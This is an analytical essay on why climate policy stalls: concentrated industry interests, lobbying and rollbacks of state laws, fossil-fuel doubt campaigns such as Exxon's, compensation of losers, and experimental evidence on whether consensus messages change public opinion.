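Suppose a $10 million campaign can move the rule's chances of passing by five percentage points in either direction. Those five points are worth $500 million to the firms, or $25 million each, so any one firm could pay for the whole campaign and still come out ahead. They are worth $750 million to the public, which is more in total but only $2.50 per person. If everyone gave four cents, the public could outspend the firm. But a person who gives nothing still gets the same $2.50 if the others give, and his four cents would change nothing if they didn't. Most people won't even take the time to find out that the rule exists.

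The political scientist James Q. Wilson built on this in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many:

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics, such as antitrust | Client politics, such as farm subsidies |
| **Benefits go to many** | Entrepreneurial politics, such as clean air | Majoritarian politics, such as labour regulation |

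The invented rule belongs at the bottom left, as do most climate laws. Wilson called this kind of politics entrepreneurial because someone, such as a campaign group or an ambitious senator, has to take up the cause for people who won't organise themselves. Concentrated costs make a law harder to pass, but not impossible. Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 almost unanimously, although its costs fell heavily on car makers and power companies.

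Climate change is harder to regulate than smog. Voters in Los Angeles could see the smog and wanted it gone that year, but most of the people who would gain from an American carbon limit can't vote in American elections because they live in other countries or haven't been born yet.

### Assets that would lose their value

For some owners, an effective climate policy means the end of the business, not just a new cost that a company can usually absorb or pass on to customers. In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, Colgan, Green and Hale describe climate politics as a contest between owners of two kinds of assets. Climate-forcing assets, such as oil fields, coal plants and cattle farms, lose value when governments cut emissions, while climate-vulnerable assets, such as coastal houses and fisheries, lose value when governments don't. They count a worker's skills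 as an asset too.

The owner of a coal mine can escape the costs of climate policy by selling the mine, but the buyer then has the same reason to fight the policy. Miners don't have that option, because they can't sell their trade. In Bełchatów, a Polish town of about 60,000 people, a coal mine and power plants employ 8,000 residents and generate a fifth of the country's electricity. Nearly everyone there depends on coal directly or indirectly. They will fight climate policy much harder than people who face a somewhat higher electricity bill.

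Colgan and colleagues also use their theory to explain behaviour that free-riding does not. A free rider wants other countries to cut their emissions while it does nothing, but Saudi Arabia has tried to weaken the IPCC's findings and slow other countries' efforts. This makes sense for a country that sells oil, because emissions cuts anywhere reduce demand for it.

The theory also allows for opposition to weaken. Owners of valuable assets have money for lobbying, and governments are afraid to let them fail, so policies that shrink fossil fuel industries also reduce opposition to later climate policies. This happened in Britain, although it closed most of its coal mines for other reasons.

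The theory predicts that owners of vulnerable assets will push back, but this prediction has held up less well so far. In 2017 investors holding $22 trillion in assets urged the G20 governments to stand by the Paris Agreement, but signing a letter takes little effort, and many large investors own oil shares too. Florida has a vast amount of coastal property at risk, yet both its senators voted in 2025 to cut back the clean-energy credits. A homeowner in Miami may lose a great deal in 2060, whereas a coal company loses money in the next financial year and knows which bill caused the loss.

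### Allies in both parties

Companies that want to stop a climate law usually have allies on the right and often on the left as well. In *Carbon Captured*, Mildenberger notes that workers in carbon-heavy industries belong to unions, and that unions fearing for their members' jobs have influence in left-wing parties. He calls this influence on both sides double representation and considers it the most important feature of climate conflict in rich democracies. It means that some people in government will want to protect coal plants whichever party wins the election.

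American history before 2010 fits the idea of double representation well. The United Mine Workers opposed the Kyoto Protocol, and the senator who led the 95–0 vote against such a treaty was a Democrat from West Virginia. Double representation also helps explain why the laws that pass tend to be lenient toward heavy industry, as with Sweden's discount for manufacturers and Europe's surplus of free permits.

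The idea that governments accommodate polluters explains less about why some countries passed climate laws and others didn't, because "accommodating" can mean anything from giving steelmakers a tax discount to abandoning the whole bill. Mildenberger argues that national institutions determine how much the polluters' allies can get. Polluters' support across parties also weakens when an industry's jobs disappear or its region changes party. By 2022 Joe Manchin was the last Democratic senator from West Virginia, but because the Senate was split 50–50, his vote alone could still block a bill that had no Republican support.

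### Weakening laws after they pass

Industries that lose a vote usually keep fighting the law after it passes. In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), the political scientist Leah Stokes follows clean-energy laws in several American states for years after they passed, and attributes their decline largely to fossil fuel companies and electric utilities. Many of these laws required utilities to get a rising share of their power from renewable sources. Legislators often passed them before anyone knew exactly what they would do, which Stokes calls the "fog of enactment". Once the effects became clear, the utilities knew what they stood to lose and went back to the legislature or the state regulator to get the laws weakened. By then, most voters had stopped paying attention.

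Texas passed such a law in 1999, and UC Santa Barbara's *Power Plays* describes how it and other states later repealed or weakened their policies. The rollback in Texas had less effect than it might have had, because wind power had become cheap there and the state now produces more of it than any other.

In Ohio, utilities helped get the state's modest clean-energy standards cut in 2019. The same law made electricity customers subsidise ageing power plants. Most of the money was for two nuclear plants, although Columbia University (2020) describes the subsidy as a bailout for coal companies. In 2023 a jury convicted the speaker of Ohio's House of taking part in a bribery scheme worth about $60 million, which the utility FirstEnergy had funded to get the law passed. Ohio is an extreme case. Stokes found successful rollbacks in Texas, Kansas and Arizona that led to no indictments, and legal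 lobbying seems to have been enough in those states.

Utilities and other industries that depended on fossil fuels "worked over several years to erode Republican support for clean energy", according to a passage quoted in a commentary on *Short Circuiting Policy*. In Kansas, many important opponents came from outside the state through conservative networks. So in at least some states, companies helped create Republican opposition.

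### What lobbying achieved

American law requires professional lobbyists to report whom they work for, how much they receive and what they lobby about. For *The climate lobby*, Brulle (2018) searched nearly two million records from these reports for twelve terms, such as "global warming", "cap and trade" and "fuel economy", and found 64,162 matching reports. He then estimated each industry's spending on climate lobbying by multiplying its total lobbying spending by the share of its reports that concerned climate.

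By one estimate, organisations spent more than $2 billion lobbying Congress about climate change from 2000 to 2016, or 3.9% of all lobbying spending. Electric utilities spent $554 million, fossil fuel companies $370 million and transport companies $252 million. Industries that supply or burn fossil fuels outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one.

Brulle did not sort the spending by position, so the ten-to-one ratio does not compare money spent against climate bills with money spent for them. He cites research showing that utilities with a lot of gas-fired power lobbied for the 2009 bill, while those with a lot of coal lobbied against it. Some companies belonged to one coalition that supported climate legislation and another that opposed it. He also assumed that a report on climate cost as much as one on anything else. His figures leave out advertising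 and grants to think tanks, so the full cost of influencing climate policy was certainly higher.

Spending on climate lobbying also rose and fell with the prospects for legislation. It was $58 million in the Congress of 2003–04, $716 million in 2009–10, when a law looked possible, and $154 million in 2015–16, when it didn't. These totals don't show whether lobbying helped or hurt climate bills, and Brulle doesn't estimate what the money achieved. He cites a study of 98 policy issues by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, which found that how much money each side had made little consistent difference, but that the existing policy had a tremendous advantage. That advantage favours industry in climate politics, since companies that burn coal need only keep the law as it is.

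The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to measure the effect of lobbying on the Waxman-Markey bill of 2009. While Congress debated the bill, people bet on whether it would pass in a prediction market, and the prices showed how likely they thought it was to become law. As Gabbatiss (2019) explains in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, Meng and Rode compared those prices with the share prices of companies that had lobbied on the bill. If a company's shares tend to rise by 1% when the odds of passage fall by ten points, investors evidently expect the law to cost it about a tenth of its value. The method identifies winners and losers without relying on what companies say, which may well be untrue.

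The more a firm expected to gain or lose from the Waxman–Markey climate bill, the more it spent on lobbying. Meng and Rode put these figures into a model in which companies lobby for their own profit, and estimated how much each side changed the bill's chance of passing. The expected winners, such as General Electric, spent more in total than the expected losers, such as Marathon Oil and Ford, but the losers' spending had more effect per dollar. According to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. Other researchers had estimated that the bill's failure would cost the world $467 billion in climate damage. Multiplying that by the 13-point drop gives the $60 billion that emLab's *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy* reports as the expected social cost of the lobbying.

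On these figures, lobbying raised the bill's chance of failure from 45% to 58%. That 13-point increase is large, but it doesn't mean that lobbying caused the bill to fail. If lobbying could only hurt the bill, it caused the failure in 13 out of every 58 cases where the bill failed, or about 22%, and the bill would have failed anyway in the rest.

Even this modest conclusion relies heavily on the model, since nobody can observe how the Senate would have treated the bill without lobbying. The starting odds came from bettors, who may have been too optimistic about a bill that never had 60 votes. The study also covers only about eighteen months of lobbying on one bill. If a coal company had spent thirty years building relationships with senators, the starting odds of 55% would already reflect most of the influence it had gained.

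An earlier paper by Meng, *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy*, estimated that the bill would have cost listed firms $150 billion in value. The climate benefit was about three times as large, so the bill looked much like the invented rule. But that benefit was spread over the whole world and several generations, which makes the winners even harder to organise.

### The campaign to spread doubt

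Companies also tried to influence what the public believed. In 1989 oil, coal, car and manufacturing interests formed the Global Climate Coalition, which fought binding limits on emissions throughout the Kyoto negotiations. It told the public that scientists did not yet understand the role of greenhouse gases well enough. In 1995 its own technical advisers wrote in a draft primer for members that the basic science of the greenhouse effect, including the potential effect of human emissions, was well established. They also examined the main arguments of sceptical scientists and found them unconvincing, but the coalition cut this assessment from the final version. BP, Shell and Ford quit in the late 1990s, and the coalition closed in 2002, after President Bush rejected Kyoto.

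In 1998 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, convened a group that drafted a plan to recruit and train sceptical scientists to speak to journalists. The group defined victory as average citizens recognising the uncertainties in climate science. The *New York Times* published details of the plan that spring. The plan is very clear evidence of the group's intent, but it can't show whether the effort worked.

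The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced this method to the tobacco industry in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). Cigarette companies had learned that they didn't need to prove smoking was safe, because governments would hesitate as long as people thought scientists were still arguing about it. Oreskes and Conway found some of the same people in both disputes. Frederick Seitz, a distinguished physicist, had run a medical research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds before he helped to found the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that in 1989 blamed much of the recent warming on the sun. Seitz and his closest allies were not climate scientists. Oreskes and Conway concluded that these men acted mainly out of a Cold War hostility to government control rather than for money. If so, the campaign was partly a political movement that industry paid for, and it would have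 had some support without that money.

Spreading doubt suits concentrated interests because it is cheap and because existing policy stays in place until there is agreement to change it. Colgan and colleagues suggest that doubt also keeps potential opponents from mobilising. Someone who owns a beach house but thinks the science is unsettled has no reason to start organising against oil companies.

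Exxon is the best-documented case. Its scientists studied carbon dioxide seriously from the late 1970s, partly because the company thought governments might one day limit fossil fuels, according to a 1980 internal plan quoted in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers. Twelve of these contained a total of 16 temperature forecasts, dating from 1977 to 2003.

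The team counted a forecast as accurate if it matched the later temperature record within the margin of error. Ten of the 16 forecasts passed. When the team counted forecasts from the same graph or table as one, ten of 12 passed. These two counts give the published range of 63% to 83%. On average the forecasts predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as forecasts by university and government scientists. The team also gave each forecast a skill score, where 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's own models averaged 72%, while the forecasts that James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

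Supran and Oreskes were not neutral. Both had given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and the Rockefeller Family Fund, which supports climate campaigns, helped to pay for the research. That is a reason to check their work, which others can do because the documents are public. A better objection is that nobody in 1982 could have known the forecasts would turn out right. Exxon's scientists also published some of the forecasts in ordinary journals, so not all of them were secret.

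A fairer standard for judging Exxon is what its own scientists expected to be able to prove, and when. They predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC held a similar view in 1990, when it said an unequivocal answer was at least a decade away. An Exxon executive who said that year that nobody had yet shown that humans were warming the planet would have been right.

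The company's executives did not simply share the honest uncertainty of the time, and by 2000 that defence was becoming harder to sustain. Lee Raymond, the chief executive, wrote that year that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had led to any significant warming. In 2005, four years after the IPCC had found human-caused warming "likely", he said much the same on television and mentioned sunspots and the wobble of the Earth. Supran and Oreskes found that the company's paid newspaper columns from 1989 to 2004 "overwhelmingly communicated doubt", while its scientists were publishing mainstream research. The company also gave tens of millions of dollars to think tanks and researchers who denied the science, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

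### Would policy have been slow anyway?

Companies spread doubt about climate science, but this does not prove that doubt delayed policy. *Merchants of Certainty*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk whose title answers Oreskes and Conway's *Merchants of Doubt*, argues that doubt mattered much less than people think. It accepts that humans are warming the planet and that organised denial is real. But coal, oil and gas supplied about 90% of the world's primary energy in 1990 and still supply 87%. Earlier environmental treaties dealt with small amounts of chemicals that industry could replace. Modern prosperity depends on burning fossil fuels, and the essay argues that no treaty could have persuaded voters to give them up quickly. In surveys, most people accept the science and support climate policy in general, but they don't want to pay much for it.

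The essay also argues that campaigners went wrong when they began to treat any mention of uncertainty as denial. Nobody knew how much carbon people would emit, how sensitive the climate would be or how well societies would adapt. That uncertainty was a good reason to act, just as people insure a house without knowing whether it will burn down. Campaigners also blamed a few villains and exaggerated what scientists could say about particular storms and floods, and so avoided the awkward question of how much voters would pay.

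The essay gives no figures for that reluctance, but two votes in Washington State provide some. In 2016, voters rejected a carbon tax that would have returned the money through cuts in other taxes, by 59% to 41%. Opponents had spent little, and some environmental groups disliked the proposal too. Two years later, voters rejected a carbon fee that would have paid for clean energy, by 57% to 43%, after oil companies and their allies had spent about $31 million against it. If industry money were the main obstacle, the first proposal should have done much better than the second. The proposals differed in other ways, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that many voters in a fairly green state would reject a carbon tax even without an oil industry campaign against it.

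Ohio's experience suggests that utilities' money, rather than voters' dislike of higher energy costs, led the state to cut its clean-energy standards. Those standards were modest, and the law that cut them, which the utilities paid for, also added a charge to people's electricity bills.

The effect of the doubt campaign is harder to test than that of the lobbying. Researchers could look for places that were exposed to more of the campaign by chance. In 1991 coal and electricity interests tried out advertisements questioning global warming in a few small cities, including Fargo, North Dakota. Researchers could compare polls from before and after such advertising, both there and in similar cities without it, to see how it affected local opinion. Historians could also check whether politicians who received the sceptics' briefings changed their positions afterwards or had already made up their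 minds. Neither kind of evidence would settle how much the campaign affected the law, because a senator who already opposes a carbon tax may repeat an argument about sunspots without having been persuaded by it.

The two explanations also overlap. How much people will pay depends on how serious they think the danger is, so a campaign that casts doubt on the danger would make them less willing to pay. A pollster who asked only about money would then record this as ordinary reluctance to pay and miss the campaign's part in causing it.

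On this evidence, the defence of jobs and assets explains more of the delay than the doubt campaign. David Boren could stop the energy tax in 1993 because he represented an oil state, and he didn't need to dispute the science. Doubt probably mattered most in the United States in the 1990s and 2000s, when it gave Republican politicians a respectable reason to oppose laws that they and their donors already disliked. High costs would have slowed every country, as the Asterisk essay argues, but they can't fully explain why some countries moved so much more slowly than others. Britain also ran mainly on fossil fuels in 1990, and it has since cut its emissions far more than the United States.

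### Paying the losers

A government could in principle end the fight over the invented rule by paying the firms to accept it, but this would be difficult in practice. Suppose it collected $35 from each of the 300 million people and divided the $10.5 billion among the firms, giving each $525 million. Every person would still be $15 better off, and each firm would gain $25 million after covering its losses. But people would notice the $35 tax long before they noticed the cleaner air. Firms would exaggerate their losses, and they might hold out for a better offer next year or doubt that a future government would keep paying.

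Governments have bought off opponents by giving them free pollution permits. The US acid rain law of 1990 gave power companies most of their sulphur permits free, with extra permits for some coal-burning states in the Midwest. The European Union did much the same with carbon permits in 2005. The EU overpaid, because many power companies charged their customers for permits they had received free. But the carbon market survived, and officials could tighten it later.

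The Waxman-Markey bill also offered free permits, and Meng found that industries entitled to them did better on the stock market. General Electric and other large companies joined environmental groups in the US Climate Action Partnership to call for a cap. Jacob Grumbach, a political scientist whom Brulle cites, doubts that many of the companies wanted one. He thinks they preferred no law and joined to make sure they could accept any law that passed, and he notes that they stopped lobbying for a cap once the threat of a law had passed. Companies are more reliable allies when they expect to sell the replacement, as DuPont did with ozone-friendly chemicals. Meng and Rode calculated that distributing the free permits differently among firms could have raised the bill's chances, although they admit that paying a law's opponents might be unpopular.

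Some governments have compensated workers and regions as well as companies. In 2018 Spain agreed with the mining unions to close most of its coal mines in return for about €250 million for early retirement, retraining and local investment. Germany passed a more expensive law in 2020, with €4.35 billion for two lignite companies and up to €40 billion for coal regions, and set a fairly late date of 2038 for ending coal power. Unions and industry, the interests that Mildenberger describes, had helped to negotiate the German plan, which made it possible to compensate them.

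Subsidies can also make a law acceptable to voters. In June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a climate law that would have raised charges on fuel and added a charge to air tickets. Two years later 59% of voters approved a law that set a target of net-zero emissions by 2050 and offered about 3 billion francs to help people replace heating systems and companies adopt new technology. The second law was more popular partly because the money came from general taxation, where few people would notice the cost.

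Many people object to paying companies that caused the harm. Colgan and colleagues compare this with the abolition of slavery in the British Empire, when Parliament compensated the slave owners and paid the enslaved people nothing. Jessica Green, one of the three, takes a harder line in a later book, described in the University of Toronto's *Existential Politics*. She argues that carbon pricing, offsets and net-zero pledges already do too much for the owners of fossil assets. She would use tax, finance and trade rules to constrain them and to create new owners of green assets, with something of their own to defend. The American subsidies of 2022 were partly an attempt to create such owners, but Congress cut many of them after three years, before some of the new factories had opened.

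## Does telling people that scientists agree change anything?

The companies that paid to spread doubt assumed that people who think scientists are still arguing won't support limits on emissions. If they were right, telling people that scientists agree should raise support. Many Americans do underestimate the agreement. In 2014 only 12% of them put agreement among climate scientists at 90% or more (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015, *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*). By 2020 about 20% put it above 90% (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022, *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*).

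### The gateway belief model

Van der Linden's team proposed that one fact could lead people to support climate policy in four steps:

1. A person underestimates how many climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate.
2. A message gives the real figure, usually 97%, and the person raises the estimate.
3. The person becomes surer that the climate is changing and that humans are the cause, and worries more about it.
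4. Because of these beliefs and this worry, the person wants more done.

People's estimate of how many scientists agree is called the "gateway" because the message is supposed to change their other beliefs only by changing that estimate. Someone who reads "97%" and still thinks that half of scientists disagree would not be expected to change their mind about anything else.

The team tested the model on 1,104 Americans in eleven groups. Ten groups saw a version of the 97% message, such as a plain sentence, a pie chart or a metaphor. The eleventh, the control group, read unrelated news. Everyone answered the same questions before and after, mostly on scales from 0 to 100. The message raised participants' average estimate of scientific agreement by 12.8 points.

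The changes at later steps were much smaller. In the team's statistical model, each extra point of perceived agreement went with 0.12 points more belief that the climate is changing and 0.15 points more belief that humans are the cause. An increase of 12.8 points therefore adds about 1.5 points to the first belief, 1.9 points to the second, and 1.3 points to worry. Support for action, the last step, rises by about half a point out of 100 when all the routes to it are added up.

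Dan Kahan, who developed the theory of identity-protective reasoning, doubted even that. In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), he reanalysed the data and found that the published averages for belief, worry and support combined people who had seen the message with people who hadn't. Once he separated them, belief that the climate was changing had risen just as much among those who had read about Star Wars instead. Afterwards, the groups differed by 1.3 points on that belief and 2.5 points on support for action, and either gap could easily be due to chance.

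Kahan was right about the averages, but the experiment was too small to settle the argument. It had eleven groups, so the control group can have had only about 100 people. Support would have had to differ by four or five points to be statistically significant, roughly nine times what the model predicts. The original team replied that it was better to compare how much each person had changed, and that by this measure the message did increase worry and belief in a human cause. *The gateway belief model* (2019) reports the team's much larger experiment, with 6,301 Americans, in which the message had a detectable effect on every outcome, including support.

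Even a large experiment can't establish that worry makes people support action, because researchers can randomly choose who sees a message but not who becomes worried. If the people who grew more worried also grew more supportive of action, worry may have been the reason, or they may have reported more of both to please the researchers.

### How the effect shrinks

The best test outside the United States is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). In 2023 the researchers surveyed 10,527 people, recruited largely through social media and mailing lists. A third of them read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing twice a day.

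The table gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average. The last column converts them into the chance that a random person who saw the climate message would score higher than a random person who didn't, assuming answers follow a bell curve. A message with no effect would give 50%.

| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | Chance of a higher score |
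|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.47 | 63.0% |
| Belief that humans are the cause | 0.10 | 52.8% |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 51.7% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 51.4% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 50.6% |

The effect on support was so small that the evidence slightly favoured no effect. Another third of the sample also read that 88% of climate scientists call climate change a crisis, and this made no further difference to belief, worry or support.

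In the 2015 American data, half a point of support is also roughly 0.02 standard deviations. So the model's supporters and critics seem to disagree less about the size of the effect than about whether it is worth having. Supporters can fairly say the message costs almost nothing and could reach millions of people.

The sample may have made the effect look smaller than it would be elsewhere. About 68% of participants had a university degree, and on average they already thought that 85% of climate scientists agreed, so there was little to correct. But the question about support asked only whether society should do more or less and didn't mention the cost, so the Washington State voters who rejected two carbon charges might well have answered "more".

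Other experiments show the same pattern. Across 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination, a single message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but raised their own belief in what the scientists said by only 0.12. Rode and colleagues pooled 20 American samples with 19,200 participants and found that messages about scientific agreement had an average effect of 0.09 on climate attitudes, about the same as other kinds of climate message.

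The way researchers ask their questions may explain part of even these small effects. Chinn and Hart (2021), in *Effects of consensus messages and political ideology on climate change attitudes*, found that the message changed sceptics' climate attitudes only when the researchers had asked about those attitudes beforehand. People who answer a question, read a correction and then see the question again may feel invited to revise their answer. Većkalov's team avoided most of this problem by asking about people's own beliefs only afterwards. But it did ask everyone to guess the level of agreement before seeing the message. The team says this makes the message more effective, and newspaper readers are not asked to do it.

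*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared a consensus message with ten other approaches among 59,440 people in 63 countries. These included frightening people about the consequences and having them write a letter for a child to read in the future. Even the most effective approaches raised belief in climate change by only 2.3 points out of 100 and support for policy by 2.6. Participants could also have real trees planted by doing a dull task, picking out numbers on a screen. None of the approaches increased the number of trees, and several reduced it, possibly because people had less patience left after the longer ones. When the researchers adjusted for the time each approach took, the consensus message did increase tree planting, but this analysis was exploratory.

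The same paper mentions that the consensus message raised policy support by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. These figures are a poor basis for planning a campaign. Romania's 411 participants were spread over twelve groups, so only about 34 of them can have read the message.

Average support for climate policy in the 63 countries was already 72%. A message that adds a percentage point or two to that is unlikely to change what governments do, particularly if the people it persuades weren't going to base their vote on the issue.

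### Do the messages backfire?

Kahan's deeper objection is that people decide who counts as an expert partly by whether they like the conclusion. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), he and two colleagues showed Americans an invented scientist with excellent credentials. When the scientist presented climate change as an established danger, people with individualistic values were over 70 percentage points less likely than people with egalitarian values to call him an expert. When he said the evidence was unsettled, the egalitarians doubted him instead. On this view, someone who hears that 97% of scientists agree may decide not to trust those scientists.

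Researchers have used the word "backfire" for several different reactions to the message that scientists agree. Republicans may find the message annoying or manipulative, and several experiments suggest that some do. They may resist it and keep their opinion. Or they may end up less convinced than if they had read nothing, and only this reaction would make the message harmful.

Two experiments found this harmful kind of backfire in parts of the American public. In 2016 John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky found it among strong believers in free markets, but a larger American study by the same researchers and a colleague did not find it again. Toby Bolsen and James Druckman found it among Republicans who knew a lot about politics. But in van der Linden's 2015 experiment, Republicans responded more to the message than Democrats.

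The pooled studies suggest that telling people that scientists agree is unlikely to backfire on average. Rode and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.06 standard deviations for conservatives, 0.08 for moderates and 0.11 for liberals, and the difference between conservatives and liberals could be due to chance. The plausible range for conservatives was almost exactly zero to 0.13. The results don't rule out a slight backfire in some groups or settings, and 20 samples are too few to detect modest differences between the parties.

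In the 27 countries, people on the right corrected their estimates of agreement slightly more than people on the left, because they started further from the truth. But among people who began at 75%, those on the left were likely to move further than those on the right. Kahan seems to be right that identity makes people resist the message, but wrong to expect it to usually push them the other way.

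It might help to explain first why agreement among scientists is worth anything. Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Understanding and Identification of Scientific Consensus*, taught this to more than 1,500 Americans who held false beliefs, then gave them a news article about what scientists agree on. This corrected more people than the article alone did on genetically modified food, but apparently not on climate change. That is what one would expect if many climate sceptics understand what a consensus is but distrust the scientists in it.

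### Fading and counter-messages

Participants in these experiments usually answer the last question within minutes of reading the message. In an American study by Tatyana Deryugina and Olga Shurchkov, the message immediately raised belief in human-caused warming but did not increase support for climate policies. Kahan points out that the gain in belief had faded six months later. People seem to remember the number for days or weeks, since Većkalov and colleagues cite studies that still found an effect on estimates of agreement after that long.

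Outside the laboratory, people also hear claims that scientists disagree. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), Americans who read the 97% message raised their estimates of agreement by about 20 percentage points. Estimates hardly changed among those who read the message and then a real petition website claiming that more than 31,000 American scientists rejected human-caused warming. The researchers also warned some participants before they saw the petition, a method they call inoculation. A general warning that some groups try to mislead the public preserved about a third of the message's effect. A detailed warning, which explained that hardly any of the signatories had a background in climate science and that some of the names were fake, preserved about two thirds.

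False claims alone also lower people's estimates of scientific agreement. In *The gateway (mis)belief model* (2025), Logemann, Rode and colleagues reanalysed two American experiments, with 207 and 755 participants, in which people read misinformation about the climate. The misinformation lowered participants' estimates of agreement, which in turn lowered their support for action. This is some of the best evidence that the doubt campaign could have worked as its sponsors intended. It doesn't show how large the effect was in the 1990s, when people saw the claims many times over many years, usually alongside other news.

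Kahan also argues that laboratory tests leave out much of what shapes opinion in real life, including rival messages and pressure from friends. American environmental groups had been publicising the consensus for about a decade before his 2017 paper, with little visible effect on public estimates of it. Van der Linden's team answers that the campaigns reached too few people and competed with a lot of misinformation. Both may be true, but a national campaign would face the same competition.

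Telling people that experts agree can change behaviour when each person can act on the information and benefit directly. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* cites a large Czech study from the COVID-19 pandemic. About 90% of Czech doctors trusted the vaccines, but most people guessed only about half. Among people who learned the real figure, vaccination was about four percentage points higher, and the difference lasted for months. Czechs who were persuaded could make themselves safer that week with a free injection, whereas nothing an American does alone after being persuaded by climate scientists will noticeably cool the planet.

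However, *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* found that messages about scientific agreement on vaccination raised people's estimates of that agreement by about ten points, but found no evidence that this increased support for vaccination.

### What reaches politicians

Governments could act on the consensus even if voters ignored it, since ministers have scientific advisers and IPCC summaries. But politicians don't necessarily know what those summaries contain. In 2022 the IPCC reported, in a summary the British government had approved, that global emissions peak by 2025 at the latest in paths that keep warming to about 1.5°C. *Publics and UK Parliamentarians Underestimate the Urgency of Peaking Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Kenny, Geese and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which fewer than 15 of 100 British members of parliament picked the right date.

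Politicians' beliefs about the climate also divide by party. Fielding, Head and colleagues surveyed 311 politicians from all levels of government for *Australian Politicians' Beliefs about Climate Change* (2012) and found that party was among the best predictors of their beliefs. Those who accept the science may still keep quiet. The researcher Rebecca Willis interviewed British MPs who worried that colleagues would see them as zealots if they talked about climate change too much, and who seldom heard about it from voters.

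American politicians tend to overestimate how conservative voters are. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) drew on surveys of 3,765 politicians in state politics and found this error in both parties, especially among Republicans. Those surveys covered other issues, but *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) also asked about carbon limits. The senior congressional aides it surveyed were often badly wrong about what people in their district or state wanted, and those who had more contact with business groups than with mass-membership groups tended to be more wrong. Only about 100 aides took part, so the details are uncertain.

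Correcting this error may do more than correcting voters' estimates of scientific agreement. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled voters across New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent half of the state's representatives the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote as their district wanted. The proposal was new, and few representatives had fixed positions on it, so similar poll results about a carbon tax would probably change fewer votes.

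Officials do use research when it is cheap to apply and threatens nobody's interests. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues told a random group of Brazilian mayors about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. Towns whose mayors heard about the research were ten percentage points more likely to start sending such letters.

The outcome is different when officials already have strong views. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) gave 954 Danish councillors simple figures comparing public and private providers of services such as schools. Many misread the figures when the better provider was the kind they disliked. More evidence made this bias worse, although the researchers had expected it to overcome the bias. American senators reading about carbon are in a very different situation,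 but it is hard to see why they would be more open-minded.

Politicians also ask for advice they don't intend to follow. When George W. Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences to check the IPCC's work in 2001, he had already rejected the Kyoto Protocol, and he didn't reconsider when the academy broadly confirmed the IPCC's findings. The request was still politically useful because it made waiting look careful.

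### Must agreement on facts come first?

Consensus messages rest on what critics call the linear model, in which scientists first agree on the facts, then the public and politicians accept them, and policy follows. Anyone who holds this view will respond to a policy defeat by asking for more research or for better communication of existing research.

The policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz attacked the idea in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004). He began with the disputed US presidential election of 2000. Experts could have studied the Florida ballots and voting machines for years, but each side would have used whichever findings helped its candidate. The country instead settled the matter through politics and the courts. Sarewitz thought environmental disputes work in much the same way. Nature is complicated, and scientists in different fields study different parts of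 it, so both sides can find respectable facts to support them. More research may only give them more to choose from. He concluded that people should first argue openly about their values, and that science could help once they had settled that argument through politics.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished decisions where people share a goal from decisions where they don't. If a tornado is approaching, everyone in the room wants to survive, so information about its path is nearly all they need. If the same people are deciding whether to allow abortion, measurements will not resolve their disagreement. Pielke thought climate change was much closer to abortion than to the tornado, and that scientists who treated it like a tornado ended up arguing about politics in scientific terms. He wanted more of them to set out a range of policies and what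 each would achieve, and to leave the choice to elected politicians.

The record since 1990 largely supports these critics. Economists who accepted the same climate science disagreed widely about how much to spend. EPA dropped its scientific objections to the endangerment finding but repealed it anyway.

But the critics underrate how much facts matter in a dispute about values. People can't weigh higher electricity bills against damage to harvests if half of them believe there will be no damage. Pielke's distinction also assumes that everyone believes the tornado is real. Oil and coal companies spent money for years to persuade Americans that climate change might not be, presumably because they expected those beliefs to affect policy.

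The usual defence of scientific consensus is that policy requires it, even though consensus alone is not enough. This is nearly right, but it depends on what scientists must agree about. Sweden needed only a credible forecast of harm to adopt its early carbon tax. It did not need proof that humans had already caused most of the warming, much less voters who knew how many scientists agreed.

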